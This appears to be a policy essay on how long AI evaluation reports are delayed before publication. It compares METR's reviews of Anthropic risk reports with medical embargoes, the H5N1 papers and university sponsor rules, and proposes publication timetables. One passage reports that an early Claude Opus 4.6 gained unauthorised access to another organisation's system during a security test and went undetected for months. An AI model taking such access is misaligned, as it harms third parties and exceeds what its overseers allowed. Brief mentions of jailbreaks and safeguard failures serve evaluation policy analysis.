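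Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting, was keeping its public commitments, and had had Gemini 2.5 checked by outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute. The reply addresses whether the tests took place but doesn't explain why the public had to wait for the results. In May the company had said a more detailed report would come with the final version. Its defence therefore depends on not counting a preview as a release, even though anyone could use the preview. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access, and to publish its safety reports on a set timetable.

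The record is more detailed for METR's review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The dates in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* allow a fairly good division of the 92 days between the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and the review's publication on 8 May:

- 29 days passed before METR began its official review on 6 March, when Anthropic shared non-public evidence.
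- METR then worked for 52 days. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April.
- The last 11 days ran from 27 April, when Anthropic received two finished versions, to publication.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review, but most of the delay in publishing it came from starting late and from the work itself. Anthropic's approval process could account for at most 24 days, counted from the first full draft. That is about a quarter of the total, and METR was probably still working for some of that time. Even if Anthropic had approved the finished text on the day it arrived, the review would have come out 81 days after the model's release.

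The exchange of drafts also had some use. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 employees in an internal survey thought Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and wrote a second version of its review to account for the correction.

Reviews can be quicker. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model is dated 11 February, and METR (2026) published its review 29 days later, on 12 March. The company had already sent METR a revised version of the report by 3 March.

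Anthropic's August risk report covers its models as of 15 July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes. In a second review on 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

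| Report | What it covers | Publication | Age at publication | Released or completed meanwhile | Time awaiting the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | A model in public use from March 2025 | Short card in April 2025, longer report in late June | About 3 weeks for the card and 3 months for the longer report | Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | None, since Google wrote the report |
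| METR's review of Anthropic's February report | Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models | 8 May 2026 | 92 days after the release of Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview for selected users, Opus 4.7 | At most 24 days after the first full draft |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Models at four companies in February and March | 19 May 2026 | 64 days after the assessment period | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Preview, with Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same day | A week to read the draft, with any other waiting unclear |
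| Jurkovic and colleagues' review of Anthropic's August report | Anthropic's models as of 15 July | 20 October 2026 | 97 days after 15 July | Claude Opus 5.5 and at least one more internal model | Unclear |
| METR's second review of the August report | Anthropic's models as of 15 July | 5 November 2026 | 113 days after 15 July | Claude Opus 5.5 and two more internal models | Unclear |

The ages in the table start from different events, so they aren't a ranking, but every METR review in the table appeared after a newer model had come into use. The last case is the most troubling because an early warning threshold is meant to give people time to prepare. By the time the public learned that the July models might have crossed that threshold, nearly four months had passed and Anthropic had finished training two more models. The company could have acted sooner, since it had its own evidence and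 was working with METR.

On the same day, METR also published a much more current report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out five days after the end of the month it describes. The investigation took 11 weeks, which suggests that evaluators already working inside a company can update their evidence shortly before they publish. It is unclear how much of that time was spent negotiating redactions.

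That speed came with broad redactions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it didn't want the details to help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions, so readers got a current conclusion but had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

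### Findings that remain useful

A finding that a model can do something dangerous generally stays useful longer than a finding that it can't. Later models are usually at least as capable, so they can probably do it too, whereas a model's failure is reassuring only until a better model arrives. Iacono thinks claims about what current AI can do, and about which model is best, are especially likely to go out of date. Findings about people and institutions, such as how far students trust AI, often stay current longer. Iacono proposes this classification but hasn't tested how quickly each kind of claim expires.

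Reassuring findings published late can mislead readers who apply them to the wrong model. In May, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe through automated research, but some companies were already using the more capable Mythos Preview. METR stated that its review did not cover Mythos Preview, but readers of AI research don't always get such a clear warning. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the conclusions in about half of the abstracts in their collection are about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

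Criticism of a method stays useful for as long as people use the method. Anthropic relied heavily on its survey of 16 employees to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, asking more people and using more neutral wording. Anthropic could use that advice for any later model.

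The same review warned that AI could greatly speed up research while people still directed it, so ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger. In its October assessment, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although people still directed the research.

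Estimates of a trend like this one also depend on old results. A test score for a model no longer in use still helps to show how quickly scores have risen, if the researchers recorded the exact version and how they tested it. Only half of the randomised trials that Bin Tareaf and colleagues could check gave enough detail to identify the version. A late result without that information is of little use, even for studying the history of the technology.

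Evidence about a company's conduct can stay useful after several of its models have been replaced. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's computer system during a security test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered this only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed the incident. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

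The owners of the affected system needed to know about the incident in January. But the seven months it took to find it are part of the evidence on whether Anthropic can detect what its models do, and they remain relevant as long as the company monitors its models in a similar way.

Successive models can also share a flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced the summer's security incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in system cards for earlier models. Those cards were still useful warnings after newer models came out, although they did not prevent the incidents.

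Evaluators can check whether an old finding still holds by repeating the most important tests on the current model. They seldom need to repeat the whole study. A few of the tasks the old model failed may be enough to show that a reassuring result no longer holds. Only three of Iacono's 40 studies clearly included such a retest. After a long company review, retesting would also require access to the successor model, which the same company may control.

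## Whether early publication spreads errors or dangerous knowledge

Faster publication keeps findings current, but it leaves less time to catch mistakes or remove details that could help someone do harm. Medical journals have long made the public wait for results while experts check them, so medicine offers the best evidence on what the extra time achieves.

### How medical journals control the date

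The New England Journal of Medicine's 1988 editorial *More on the Ingelfinger rule* distinguished two rules that journals use. One, the news embargo, applies to papers the journal has already accepted. Reporters get copies early and promise not to publish a story before a set time, usually when the paper comes out.

The Ingelfinger rule applies much earlier. Franz Ingelfinger, editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, announced in 1969 that the journal would not publish a study whose main findings had already appeared elsewhere, including in newspapers. His successor described the policy as a way to discourage early reports in the medical and popular press (Relman, 1981, *The Ingelfinger Rule*). Other journals adopted it, and according to the *Health Journalism Glossary* of AHCJ, an association of health reporters, some researchers became unwilling to discuss work they had already presented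 at conferences.

A news embargo usually lasts days, but the Ingelfinger rule can keep authors from publicizing their findings for months during peer review. Journals have relaxed the rule. *Overlapping Publications*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), allows a journal to consider a paper already posted as a preprint, though posting may affect editors' interest in it.

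Both rules have exceptions for urgent findings. In a public health emergency, the editors' committee wants researchers to release information with immediate health implications without fear of losing the chance to publish in a journal. David Resnik's *Electronic Preprints and the Ingelfinger Rule*, in Bioethics Today, lists older exceptions for conference abstracts, testimony to government committees and research that health authorities consider urgent. The committee thinks such urgency is very rare and wants public health authorities, rather than authors, to decide on early release and take responsibility for it.

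### The arguments over news embargoes

ICMJE's *Journals and the Media* defends the news embargo. Reporters with the same deadline can prepare carefully instead of racing each other, and doctors can read the full paper by the time patients ask about it. Simultaneous release also matters when a result could move share prices. The committee acknowledges criticism that embargoes serve the journals' own interests and slow the spread of findings, but believes the benefits are greater.

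Vincent Kiernan, a journalist who studied the system, disagrees that embargoes make reporting more accurate. In an essay for the American Physical Society, he points out that reporters cover court rulings, tax bills and plane crashes accurately without an embargo. He thinks a reporter with a week to write a story will often make the same mistakes as one with a day. His larger complaint is that a steady supply of embargoed papers leads reporters to cover the same few journals and neglect fraud, failed research and mistreated patients. But according to Discover, he conceded at a 2009 debate that the "real problem is not the embargo" but competition and deadlines in newsrooms.

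Kiernan would still let experts review a paper before its release. He wants authors to be free to publicise it as soon as a journal accepts it, so he and the editors disagree only about the time between acceptance and publication. For most medical papers, a delay of a few days at that stage does little harm.

Ivan Oransky, a medical journalist who ran the blog Embargo Watch, found cases where embargoes made reporting less accurate. *Embargoes* (Oransky, 2011) describes some that lasted less than an hour, too short for reporters to check the findings. In 2010 NASA set off wild speculation by announcing a news conference about a finding that would affect the search for extraterrestrial life. The embargo kept reporters who had the paper from correcting the rumours by saying that it was about bacteria that supposedly used arsenic in place of phosphorus. Other scientists soon disputed the finding,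 and the journal *Science* retracted the paper in 2025.

Some embargoes also stop reporters from checking a story. Scientific American's *How the FDA Manipulates the Media* describes "close-hold" embargoes, under which reporters got early information from the US drug regulator only if they agreed not to question outside experts until the agency gave permission. The extra time can't improve a story much if reporters can't use it to ask those experts whether the official account is right.

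### Two results from the pandemic

In 2020, researchers in Britain helped the public by discussing a discovery before publication. Vivian Siegel, a former journal editor, had written four years earlier in *The logic of journal embargoes* (The Conversation) that she knew of no such case.

The RECOVERY trial tested possible treatments for COVID-19 in British hospitals. It stopped recruiting patients for its test of dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, on 8 June 2020. Eight days later the researchers announced the main result in the University of Oxford press release *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020). Among patients on ventilators, about 29% of those who got the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41% of those who got usual care. Patients on oxygen alone benefited less, and patients who needed neither did not benefit.

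Some doctors objected when a drug treatment was announced in a press release, without a paper they could examine. But Britain's chief medical officers recommended the drug only four hours after the announcement, according to *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, a review of pandemic research.

Only weeks earlier, a peer-reviewed paper had misled health officials. On 22 May *The Lancet* published an analysis of hospital records from Surgisphere, a small American company. The records supposedly covered about 96,000 patients, and the analysis linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths among people with COVID-19. The World Health Organization (WHO) paused its trial of the drug. Outside researchers then noticed, among other problems, that the paper counted more deaths in Australian hospitals than Australia had officially recorded. Surgisphere refused to give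 independent auditors the full data, and three of the four authors retracted the paper.

| | Dexamethasone | Hydroxychloroquine |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Randomised trial comparing 2,104 patients on the drug with 4,321 on usual care | Hospital records that nobody outside Surgisphere could verify |
| First public | 16 June 2020, in a press release | 22 May 2020, in a peer-reviewed journal |
| First official response | 16 June, a recommendation to use the drug | 25 May, a pause in the WHO's trial |
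| Full paper | Preprint on 22 June, journal article on 17 July | 22 May |
| What happened next | The article differed only trivially from the announcement | Retracted on 4 June, after 13 days |

*Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* reports that RECOVERY released its own hydroxychloroquine result the day after the retraction, eleven days before the dexamethasone announcement. The trial found that the drug didn't save lives. The Surgisphere paper was therefore right that doctors shouldn't rely on hydroxychloroquine, but nobody could trust its evidence, and it interrupted research that could have settled the question.

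Peer review failed in that case because reviewers normally judge the manuscript and don't inspect the original records. Another month of such review would probably not have exposed the problem. The RECOVERY researchers skipped journal review at first, but they had randomly assigned thousands of patients to treatments under a plan written in advance, so most safeguards against error were in place before they had a result.

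Knowlson and Torgerson (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, estimated how many more people would have died if doctors had waited for a journal to publish the dexamethasone findings. From 16 June to 15 July, British hospitals admitted about 6,980 people with COVID-19, and about 4,400 of them could safely take dexamethasone and were ill enough to benefit. The drug would have saved around 260. The estimate assumes that every hospital followed the advice immediately and that none would have used the steroid otherwise, so the true number is probably lower.

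If those lives were spread evenly over the month, waiting six days for the preprint would have meant losing about 50 of them, a fifth as many as waiting for the journal.

### How often review changes a conclusion

Researchers have compared preprints with the journal articles that followed to see what the extra checking changes. The table covers three of these comparisons: *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022), *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), and *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* (Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues, 2024).

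| Comparison | Papers compared | Changes in the main conclusion | Median time from preprint to article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brierley and colleagues | 184 biology and medical papers, published by April 2020 | Major change in 17.2% of COVID-19 abstracts and 7.2% of others | Not given |
| Bai and colleagues | 119 randomised trials on COVID-19 | Changed in 2 trials (2%) | 186 days |
| Davidson and colleagues | 109 randomised trials of COVID-19 drugs | None | 121 days |

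The rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Brierley and colleagues counted any distinct change in a main conclusion as a major change. Most of these changes didn't alter the paper's overall message, and only one abstract contradicted its earlier version. Bai and colleagues counted a conclusion as changed only if it switched between finding and not finding a benefit. One of their two cases was a preprint that its authors withdrew after finding errors in their analysis.

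Smaller changes were common. Bai and colleagues found at least one substantial difference in 65 of the 119 trials, such as a new secondary outcome or a different statistical method. But when the measured effect changed, it typically moved by about 1% or less. Davidson and colleagues, however, cite an earlier comparison of 139 COVID-19 studies, not all of them randomised, in which 24% of the abstracts' conclusions changed. *An evaluation of the preprints produced*, on preprints from the 2022 mpox outbreak, reports three changes that reversed a study's conclusion.

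These comparisons leave out preprints that never became articles, which may be the worst ones. Of the 152 trials Bai and colleagues started with, 33 had not appeared in a journal by October 2022, and small trials and those with a high risk of bias were less likely to appear. If all 33 had reached the wrong conclusion, the share of unreliable preprints would rise from 2% to 23%. The comparisons also miss false conclusions that reviewers left unchanged, as they did in the Surgisphere paper.

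Even a fairly high error rate wouldn't have justified holding back the dexamethasone result. Suppose there was a 17% chance that the result was wrong, and that a month of journal review would certainly have revealed this. Waiting would then have had an 83% chance of leading to 260 avoidable deaths, or about 216 expected deaths. For the wait to be worthwhile, the drug would have had to kill about 1,270 people if the result was wrong (216 ÷ 0.17), more than a quarter of the 4,400 who would get it. A trial of this size would almost certainly have revealed such a high death rate.

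The case for early publication is weaker when the evidence is weak. Davidson and colleagues mention two small, biased preprints suggesting that smoking protected people from COVID-19, after which nicotine purchases rose in some countries. Nobody needed that finding urgently, and acting on it could do lasting harm. How long to wait therefore depends on how strong the study is and what people will do with it.

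Preprints make mistakes easier to find. Science Chronicle (2025) reports a study in which the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints and 139 days for journal articles. Part of the difference may be because preprints are easier to withdraw, but readers still learned sooner which papers to ignore.

### Errors in AI results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them. One contained a sign error in its argument, and the other two depended on that argument, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

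The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2% of the total. More errors may turn up, because only about 42% of the main results had a computer-checked proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but some to have serious faults.

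Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while a later Infobae article credited outside experts. If OpenAI is right, it could have caught the error by finishing its audit before publication, perhaps with a delay of only a day. But if outside experts found the error, they did so because the work was published, and a private delay might have achieved nothing.

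Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the computer-checked manuscripts first. The reliable results would then have come out at once, and only the doubtful ones would have been delayed. This would also have helped readers, because the summaries alone ran to about 40 pages. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant to him, only one of which was computer-checked. A few more weeks of delay would have done little harm, since no patient or customer was waiting for these theorems.

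An OpenAI manager made a more embarrassing mistake in October 2025 by announcing that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. OpenAI's researchers had misunderstood the label, and they deleted most of their posts. The search was useful, but one message to Bloom before the announcement could have prevented the mistake.

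Evaluators and developers make similar mistakes, such as METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, the missing answer in Anthropic's employee survey and the faulty biology questions in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. Someone familiar with the test could find any of these errors in days. Errors in the underlying studies or data take much longer to find. In May 2025, after months of peer review, a Springer Nature journal published a study claiming that ChatGPT greatly improved students' learning. Other researchers had cited it hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it over concerns about its reliability, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

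Accuracy is a good reason to let a developer read a draft for a week or two, but not to delay publication for months. If the evidence is in doubt, evaluators need the original records or a second team to repeat the test, and a longer review of the draft won't provide either.

### The dispute over the bird flu papers

Errors can be corrected after publication, but readers who have learned a dangerous method will still know it. Governments faced this problem in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States found that H5N1 bird flu could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

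The US government, which had funded the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers before *Science* and *Nature* published them. On 20 December 2011 officials announced that the panel had advised publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The panel couldn't compel the journals to agree, but both journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to give the full versions to scientists and health agencies that needed them.

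In January 2012 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but it lasted a year. Experts convened by the WHO met in February and rejected the panel's approach. They preferred to publish both papers in full after a delay, to allow time to explain the research to the public and review the safety of the laboratories. Supporters of full publication argued that countries with outbreaks needed the details to recognise dangerous strains.

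The American panel met again at the end of March to review revised papers and hear non-public information. Its members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his final version abroad. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, 134 and 185 days after the December announcement.

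Both papers came out with their methods included, so the delay did not keep them secret. Officials also failed to find a workable way to share the details only with those who needed them, partly because of export and freedom of information laws. But the researchers used the time to explain their results more clearly, which helped to change some panel members' minds. In March the US government also introduced a policy requiring its agencies to review risky research of this kind while it was under way, instead of waiting for a finished paper. Officials might have written that policy without holding up the papers, though the dispute made it more urgent.

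The main conclusion was already public during those months. Fouchier had described his findings at a conference in September 2011, and newspapers had reported them widely by December. So before the papers came out, governments could improve their monitoring of bird flu, and critics could argue that nobody should do such experiments. If the panel had also asked the journals to withhold the conclusion, and the news had not already spread, hardly anyone outside government could have joined that argument.

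### Withholding a method and withholding a warning

A dangerous method usually stays dangerous, so embargoing a whole report often protects against the method only until the embargo ends, and the delay permanently makes the report's warning about the risk less useful. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing the warning promptly without the method.

If evaluators found a way to get an AI model to help with a dangerous biological task, they could publish how often the safeguard failed and how much the model's help improved people's performance, but leave out their prompts, the model's answers and the specific task. A hospital or a legislator could act on the published version, but someone trying to misuse the model would still have to find the weakness.

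Even a warning without details can reveal that a task is possible, which may encourage people who would otherwise have given up. If the warning names the model, they also know where to try. If the developer can repair the weakness, this risk justifies delaying publication, with a deadline, as with software flaws.

Readers also can't check a warning whose evidence is missing. The American panel had to weigh this against the danger of the bird flu methods, and its original compromise was unworkable because no one had set up a restricted channel for sharing them. AI evaluators have an easier task, because government institutes such as Britain's already handle sensitive test results. A second team could read the full evidence under the same security rules and publish only whether it agreed with the conclusion.

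Companies could still describe an embarrassing conclusion as dangerous to suppress it. To test such a claim, someone independent of the company could ask what each disputed sentence would enable an attacker to do that they couldn't do before. A sentence reporting that a model failed 30 of 100 safety tests would normally pass this check, but the wording of the prompts that made it fail would not.

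## How to judge an embargo on an AI evaluation

Evaluators can decide what to leave out of a report by asking what each disputed sentence would give an attacker, but that doesn't settle when they should publish the rest. The best time to choose a date is before testing starts, when neither the developer nor the evaluator knows whether the result will be embarrassing. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, OpenAI has said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing. They could include a publication date in the same agreement.

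### A procedure in four steps

1. List the decisions that the evaluation should inform, and work out the latest useful date for each.
2. Write down every reason for delay, with the shortest delay that would satisfy it.
3. If the full report can't meet a date, ask whether a summary, a redacted report or a private warning could.
4. Find out who can extend the delay, whether the report comes out automatically if nobody acts, and whether outsiders know that the embargo exists.

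According to UK AISI, its French counterpart INESIA, the national institute for evaluating AI, advises evaluators with limited time to first establish how their work bears on a decision. Canada's ISED also advises evaluators to state why they developed a test, which risks it covers and where its results apply.

| Decision | Who needs the finding | Date to use |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the model | The developer, and outsiders who might press it to wait | The planned launch |
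| Use inside the company | The developer, and any authority that supervises it | The day staff or AI agents first use the model |
| Purchase | Customers | The day of the contract. With many buyers there is no single date, and every week of delay costs something |
| Regulation | Legislators and officials | The vote, or the end of a consultation |
| Training of a successor | The developer and its board | The start of training, or the last point at which changes are cheap |

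Internal use is easy to overlook when judging an embargo because it may begin before outside testers see the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends that developers disclose how they decide to scale up their models and how they limit the risks of using them internally. An embargo that lasts until launch keeps outsiders from learning about those risks while internal use is under way.

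If evaluators deliver a draft on day *f* and the developer's review takes *r* days, the report can inform a decision on day *d* only if

*f* + *r* + *a* ≤ *d*

where *a* is again the time people need to act. The longest acceptable review is therefore *d* − *a* − *f*. If that number is negative, even immediate publication is too late, and the parties have to test earlier, postpone the decision or send a shorter warning first.

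### How long universities let sponsors delay publication

Universities have limited review periods for decades. In June 1994 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, proposed 30 days as a reasonable delay when a company sponsors university research. Several of the 18 respondents thought this too short. The final guidance, *Developing Sponsored Research Agreements* (1994), accepts a delay of 30 to 60 days while a sponsor considers commercial uses of a finding or files a patent application, and lets institutions choose a shorter or longer period in particular cases. NIH prepared it after reviewing 375 agreements from 100 organisations and still lists it among its policy resources.

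A model contract clause from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, gives the sponsor a draft at least 45 days before the researchers submit it. The sponsor can check the draft for confidential information it provided and for inventions worth patenting, then ask for more time to file a patent application. Review and filing together generally take less than 120 days, according to the National Academies, and shorter periods may suit fast-moving fields.

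Findings in AI evaluation can go out of date quickly. If a developer replaces a model after six months, a 60-day delay takes up a third of the time in which findings about the newest model are current. Evaluators also seldom describe anything a developer would want to patent, so the main reason for longer university embargoes rarely applies.

A developer's right to object to a report could expire by default, as a sponsor's right to license an invention does under NIH's guidance. The guidance suggests giving the sponsor no more than six months to decide. After that, the university can offer the invention to anyone, and the sponsor normally has no right to match another company's offer.

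### The fundamental research rule

American export rules distinguish a short review from control over publication. In 1985 the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring military technology from American universities, but its directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, kept most university science open. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and product development.

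If national security required secrecy for federally funded work of this kind, the government had to classify it. Agencies had to consider classification before awarding a grant and could review grants periodically afterwards. Without classification, they could restrict publication only if a statute allowed it. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021), a guide for its researchers updated in May 2025, still uses the directive's definition.

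The export regulations apply the idea to contracts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023), such technology and software are exempt from the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them, which requires that they be free to do so without restriction. A sponsor may still review a draft for either of two purposes:

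- to protect patent rights, as long as the review delays publication only temporarily
- to stop researchers from inadvertently revealing proprietary information that the sponsor gave them

The rule doesn't define "temporary" as a specific number of days. If researchers accept other restrictions, their work loses the exemption until those restrictions expire or the parties remove them. A sponsor's right to refuse publication for any reason goes well beyond both permitted reviews, so a university that agreed to give a sponsor that right would probably lose the exemption for that project. The separate regulations on arms exports are stricter and don't explicitly allow either kind of review, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Publication Rights*.

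The most useful part of the export rule for AI is its limit to information the sponsor supplied. That would include a developer's training records but not an evaluator's own test score. OpenAI's published contract terms also treat scores from unreleased models as the company's confidential information. The export rule doesn't make those terms improper, since it only decides which research needs an export licence, and tests of a commercial product may not count as fundamental research. But it does show that regulators and universities can distinguish reviewing findings for secrets from having a right to approve them, and have written that distinction into contracts.

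### Default limits for AI evaluations

These precedents and current practice in AI and software security suggest three limits. Seven days should be enough to correct facts and request redactions, since four developers accepted a one-week review for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. A weakness that attackers could use may justify up to 30 days for repairs, the period Anthropic and Project Zero are adopting for serious software flaws. For delays of up to 60 days, the developer should have to publicly state a specific reason, such as a patent application.

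The periods should run at the same time instead of adding up to 97 days. Their lengths are a judgement, because nobody has compared evaluation agreements with different limits. The right length in a given case depends on the decisions at stake. The dates in the four cases below are illustrative.

### A dangerous ability found before release

Suppose evaluators find that an unreleased model can carry out serious cyberattacks. METR had four weeks with GPT-5 before its release, but the British institute estimates that testing alone can take that long. Six weeks would leave time for review, repairs and public discussion.

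| Days before release | Step |
|---|---|
| 42 | Evaluators receive the model. They announce that a test has begun and that a report will appear at least a week before any release |
| 42 to 14 | Evaluators run the tests, and tell the developer and government testers about serious weaknesses on the day they find them |
| 14 | The developer receives the draft |
| 7 | Evaluators publish what the model can do, how often its safeguards failed and which problems remain, without the methods |
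| 7 to 0 | Outsiders respond. The developer finishes its repairs, and evaluators retest the version that customers will use |

The retest matters because evaluations are part of a cycle of testing and fixing, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR. The British institute found its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration before the release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Customers therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

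Publishing a warning before a model is released is safer in one respect than publishing it afterwards, because most attackers can't use the model yet. The attack method should still stay secret, since it might also work on models that are already public.

The developer will mainly object that rivals get a week's notice of its new model. METR has already come close to this timetable. Its list of updates dates its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol to 26 June 2026, 13 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, though some users may have had the model earlier. Whether giving the public that week is worth the commercial cost depends on how much say outsiders should have in a launch, which is a question of values.

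Even if the report is on time, a developer could launch before it by moving the launch date forward, so the agreement should bar launch until seven days after publication. This rule can't affect a decision the developer has already made about internal use, where only the private warning on the day of discovery can help.

### An incident report

After an AI system causes harm, the people affected need instructions before anyone can explain the cause. Other companies need to know whether their systems have the same fault, and legislators need a reliable account.

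| Days since discovery | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer privately tells those affected what happened and what they should do |
| 3 | The developer reports to the authorities |
| 7 | The developer announces the incident, the investigators and the date of their report |
| 23 | The developer receives the investigators' draft |
| 30 | The investigators publish what they have established, what remains uncertain and what the developer removed |
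| 90 | They publish a final report, including whether the repairs worked |

If attackers could still exploit the fault on day 7, the announcement should leave out how the fault works. A month is a realistic deadline for a first report, since the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in took 28 days from the first visit to publication.

That investigation also shows why a second report is useful. OpenAI initially gave the researchers only two days on site, and they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' work was often incomplete, wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Another two months would have let people check a larger sample by hand. But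 if the researchers had published nothing until then, other companies would have waited two more months to learn how large the attack was.

### A quarterly report on internal practices

A report by evaluators working inside a company can inform its board, investors, legislators and people planning the next training run. For a quarter from October to December, the timetable could be:

- 1 October: the evaluators and the developer publish the scope of the work, the kinds of information that the developer may remove and the date of the report.
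- During the quarter: the evaluators take urgent findings to the board within two days. If a serious problem remains unresolved after 14 days, they publish a short notice about it.
- 8 January: the developer receives the draft.
- 15 January: the developer's time to request redactions ends, and an independent reader starts to rule on disputed passages.
- 22 January: the evaluators publish the report. Any passage still in dispute stays out, but doesn't delay the rest.

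If evaluators make discoveries evenly through the 92 days, the average finding will be 68 days old when the report appears. Publishing a few important figures a week after each month ends would cut the average age of those figures to about 22 days.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows why the date matters. METR reported that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, so investors could read the assessment before deciding whether to buy. A company with an open-ended right to approve publication would have had a strong reason to delay its answer until after the sale.

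The redactions covered the analysis of what might slow progress down, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the cause of the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and help others move faster, which would make the risks worse.

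That is a serious reason to redact, but it wouldn't have justified delaying the conclusions. Thezvi reports that the assessment led many readers to expect faster progress, so it was useful even without the redacted evidence. The reason for redacting will weaken as other companies discover the same techniques, so each redaction could expire after six months unless the developer renewed it and explained why.

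### A benchmark score for buyers

A score on a test of ordinary office work doesn't help attackers, so the only good reason to delay publishing it is to check that it's correct. For example, evaluators might start testing on the day a model is released and send the developer the score on day 10, along with the settings they used and examples of the model's errors. The developer would then have seven days to point out mistakes in the evaluation, and the evaluators would publish on day 17.

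A hospital that plans to buy on day 30 and needs 10 days to act must have the score by day 20, so publication on day 17 leaves three days to spare. With a 45-day approval process, the score would appear on day 55, 35 days too late. Evaluators who test several developers' models should publish all the scores on one date, so that a slow answer from one company doesn't delay the comparison.

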